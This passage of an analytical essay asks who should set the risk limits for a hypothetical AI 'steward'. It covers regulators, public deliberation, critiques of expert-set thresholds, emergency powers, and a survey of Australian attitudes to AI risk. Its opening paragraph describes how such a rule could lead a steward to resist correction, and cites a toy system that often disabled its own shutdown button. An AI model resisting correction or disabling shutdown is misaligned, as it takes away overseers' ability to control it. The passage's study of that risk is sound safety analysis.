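The rule can also give a steward a reason to resist correction. A risk-first steward would see any plan to relax its rule as a threat to humanity. If people tightened the limit on a steward that maximised benefits, it would lose benefits by its own measure. Making the steward protect people's power instead doesn't fully solve this, since Heitzig and Potham's toy system often disabled the button that would destroy it. Keeping the threshold outside the part that makes predictions, as in the 2026 design, would help because the predictor would have no goal that changing the threshold could frustrate.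 The remaining danger would come from whoever controlled the threshold.

### Who sets the number

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares four other dangerous industries (nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation) and finds that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable after weighing it against a technology's benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits for AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set them through collective deliberation. But no regulator has authority over the whole world, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

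*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have filled this gap themselves. It also argues that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has skewed the levels of risk they propose, and that decisions about acceptable harm to human life need democratic deliberation.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue more broadly against leaving such decisions to the people who study existential risk. They say the field's most influential work combines utilitarianism, hopes for an enhanced "posthuman" species and an overriding concern for the distant future, and that few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

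These values affect what a limit covers as well as how strict it is. Under Bostrom's definition, a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. A steward using that definition would have to count a permanent ban on advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, while one that counted only extinction could impose the ban and stay within its limit. Cremer and Kemp suggest studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, because people agree much more about extinction.

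Cremer and Kemp also warn that fear of extinction is an ideal excuse for emergency powers, which often outlast the emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin today's surveillance network. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for each disaster's severity. An AI steward would be an emergency power on a much larger scale, and neither an election nor death would end it.

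The critics concede that an unusual view may still be correct. A public vote also has flaws, since future generations can't take part and a majority could impose a risk on people who gain little from it. But the critique gives a good reason not to let a small group of experts set the limit alone, especially when the limit depends so heavily on moral views that most people don't share.

A survey provides some evidence of what the public would choose. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which it estimates causes about 150 deaths a year. An extinction risk of 1 in 53 million a year, which is within a factor of two of Russell's limit, would cause the same number of deaths on average among eight billion people. But the respondents didn't choose that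 figure, and some may have been thinking of chatbots or self-driving cars.

When asked directly about trade-offs, 80% of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. On the person-affecting view, a ten-year delay to an AI that would end ageing is justified only if it cuts the risk by about 8 percentage points, so this cut of 4.5 points would not be enough. Bostrom's 2003 argument would justify a delay of about 45 million years for the same cut. The public's answer falls between the two but is much closer to the person-affecting one.

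Half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If a catastrophe means death, a person with 40 years left would turn down about 20 extra years to avoid an expected loss of 0.4 years. They may care about humanity's survival beyond their own lives, or doubt that the benefits would arrive. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. A steward using Jones's cut-off of 1.7% a year would impose a risk that about half of the respondents reject.

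One survey in a rich country can't settle a limit for the world. By Jones's reasoning, people in poorer countries might accept more risk. Answers to questions about unfamiliar probabilities can also change with the wording. Asking people to deliberate for several days with experts who disagree with one another would be a better test, and repeating it in many countries would show whether any one number had wide support.

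People will also want to change the number as they learn more. If they loosen a limit too far, a catastrophe could end their chance to correct it, whereas tightening it too far loses them benefits but can usually be undone, unless the steward has made the change permanent. They could therefore require a large majority and a waiting period to loosen a limit, and let a tighter one take effect at once but expire after a few years unless they renewed it. This would protect against a rash vote, but if a treatment that would save a million people a year needed a looser limit, a two-year waiting period would mean two million more deaths.
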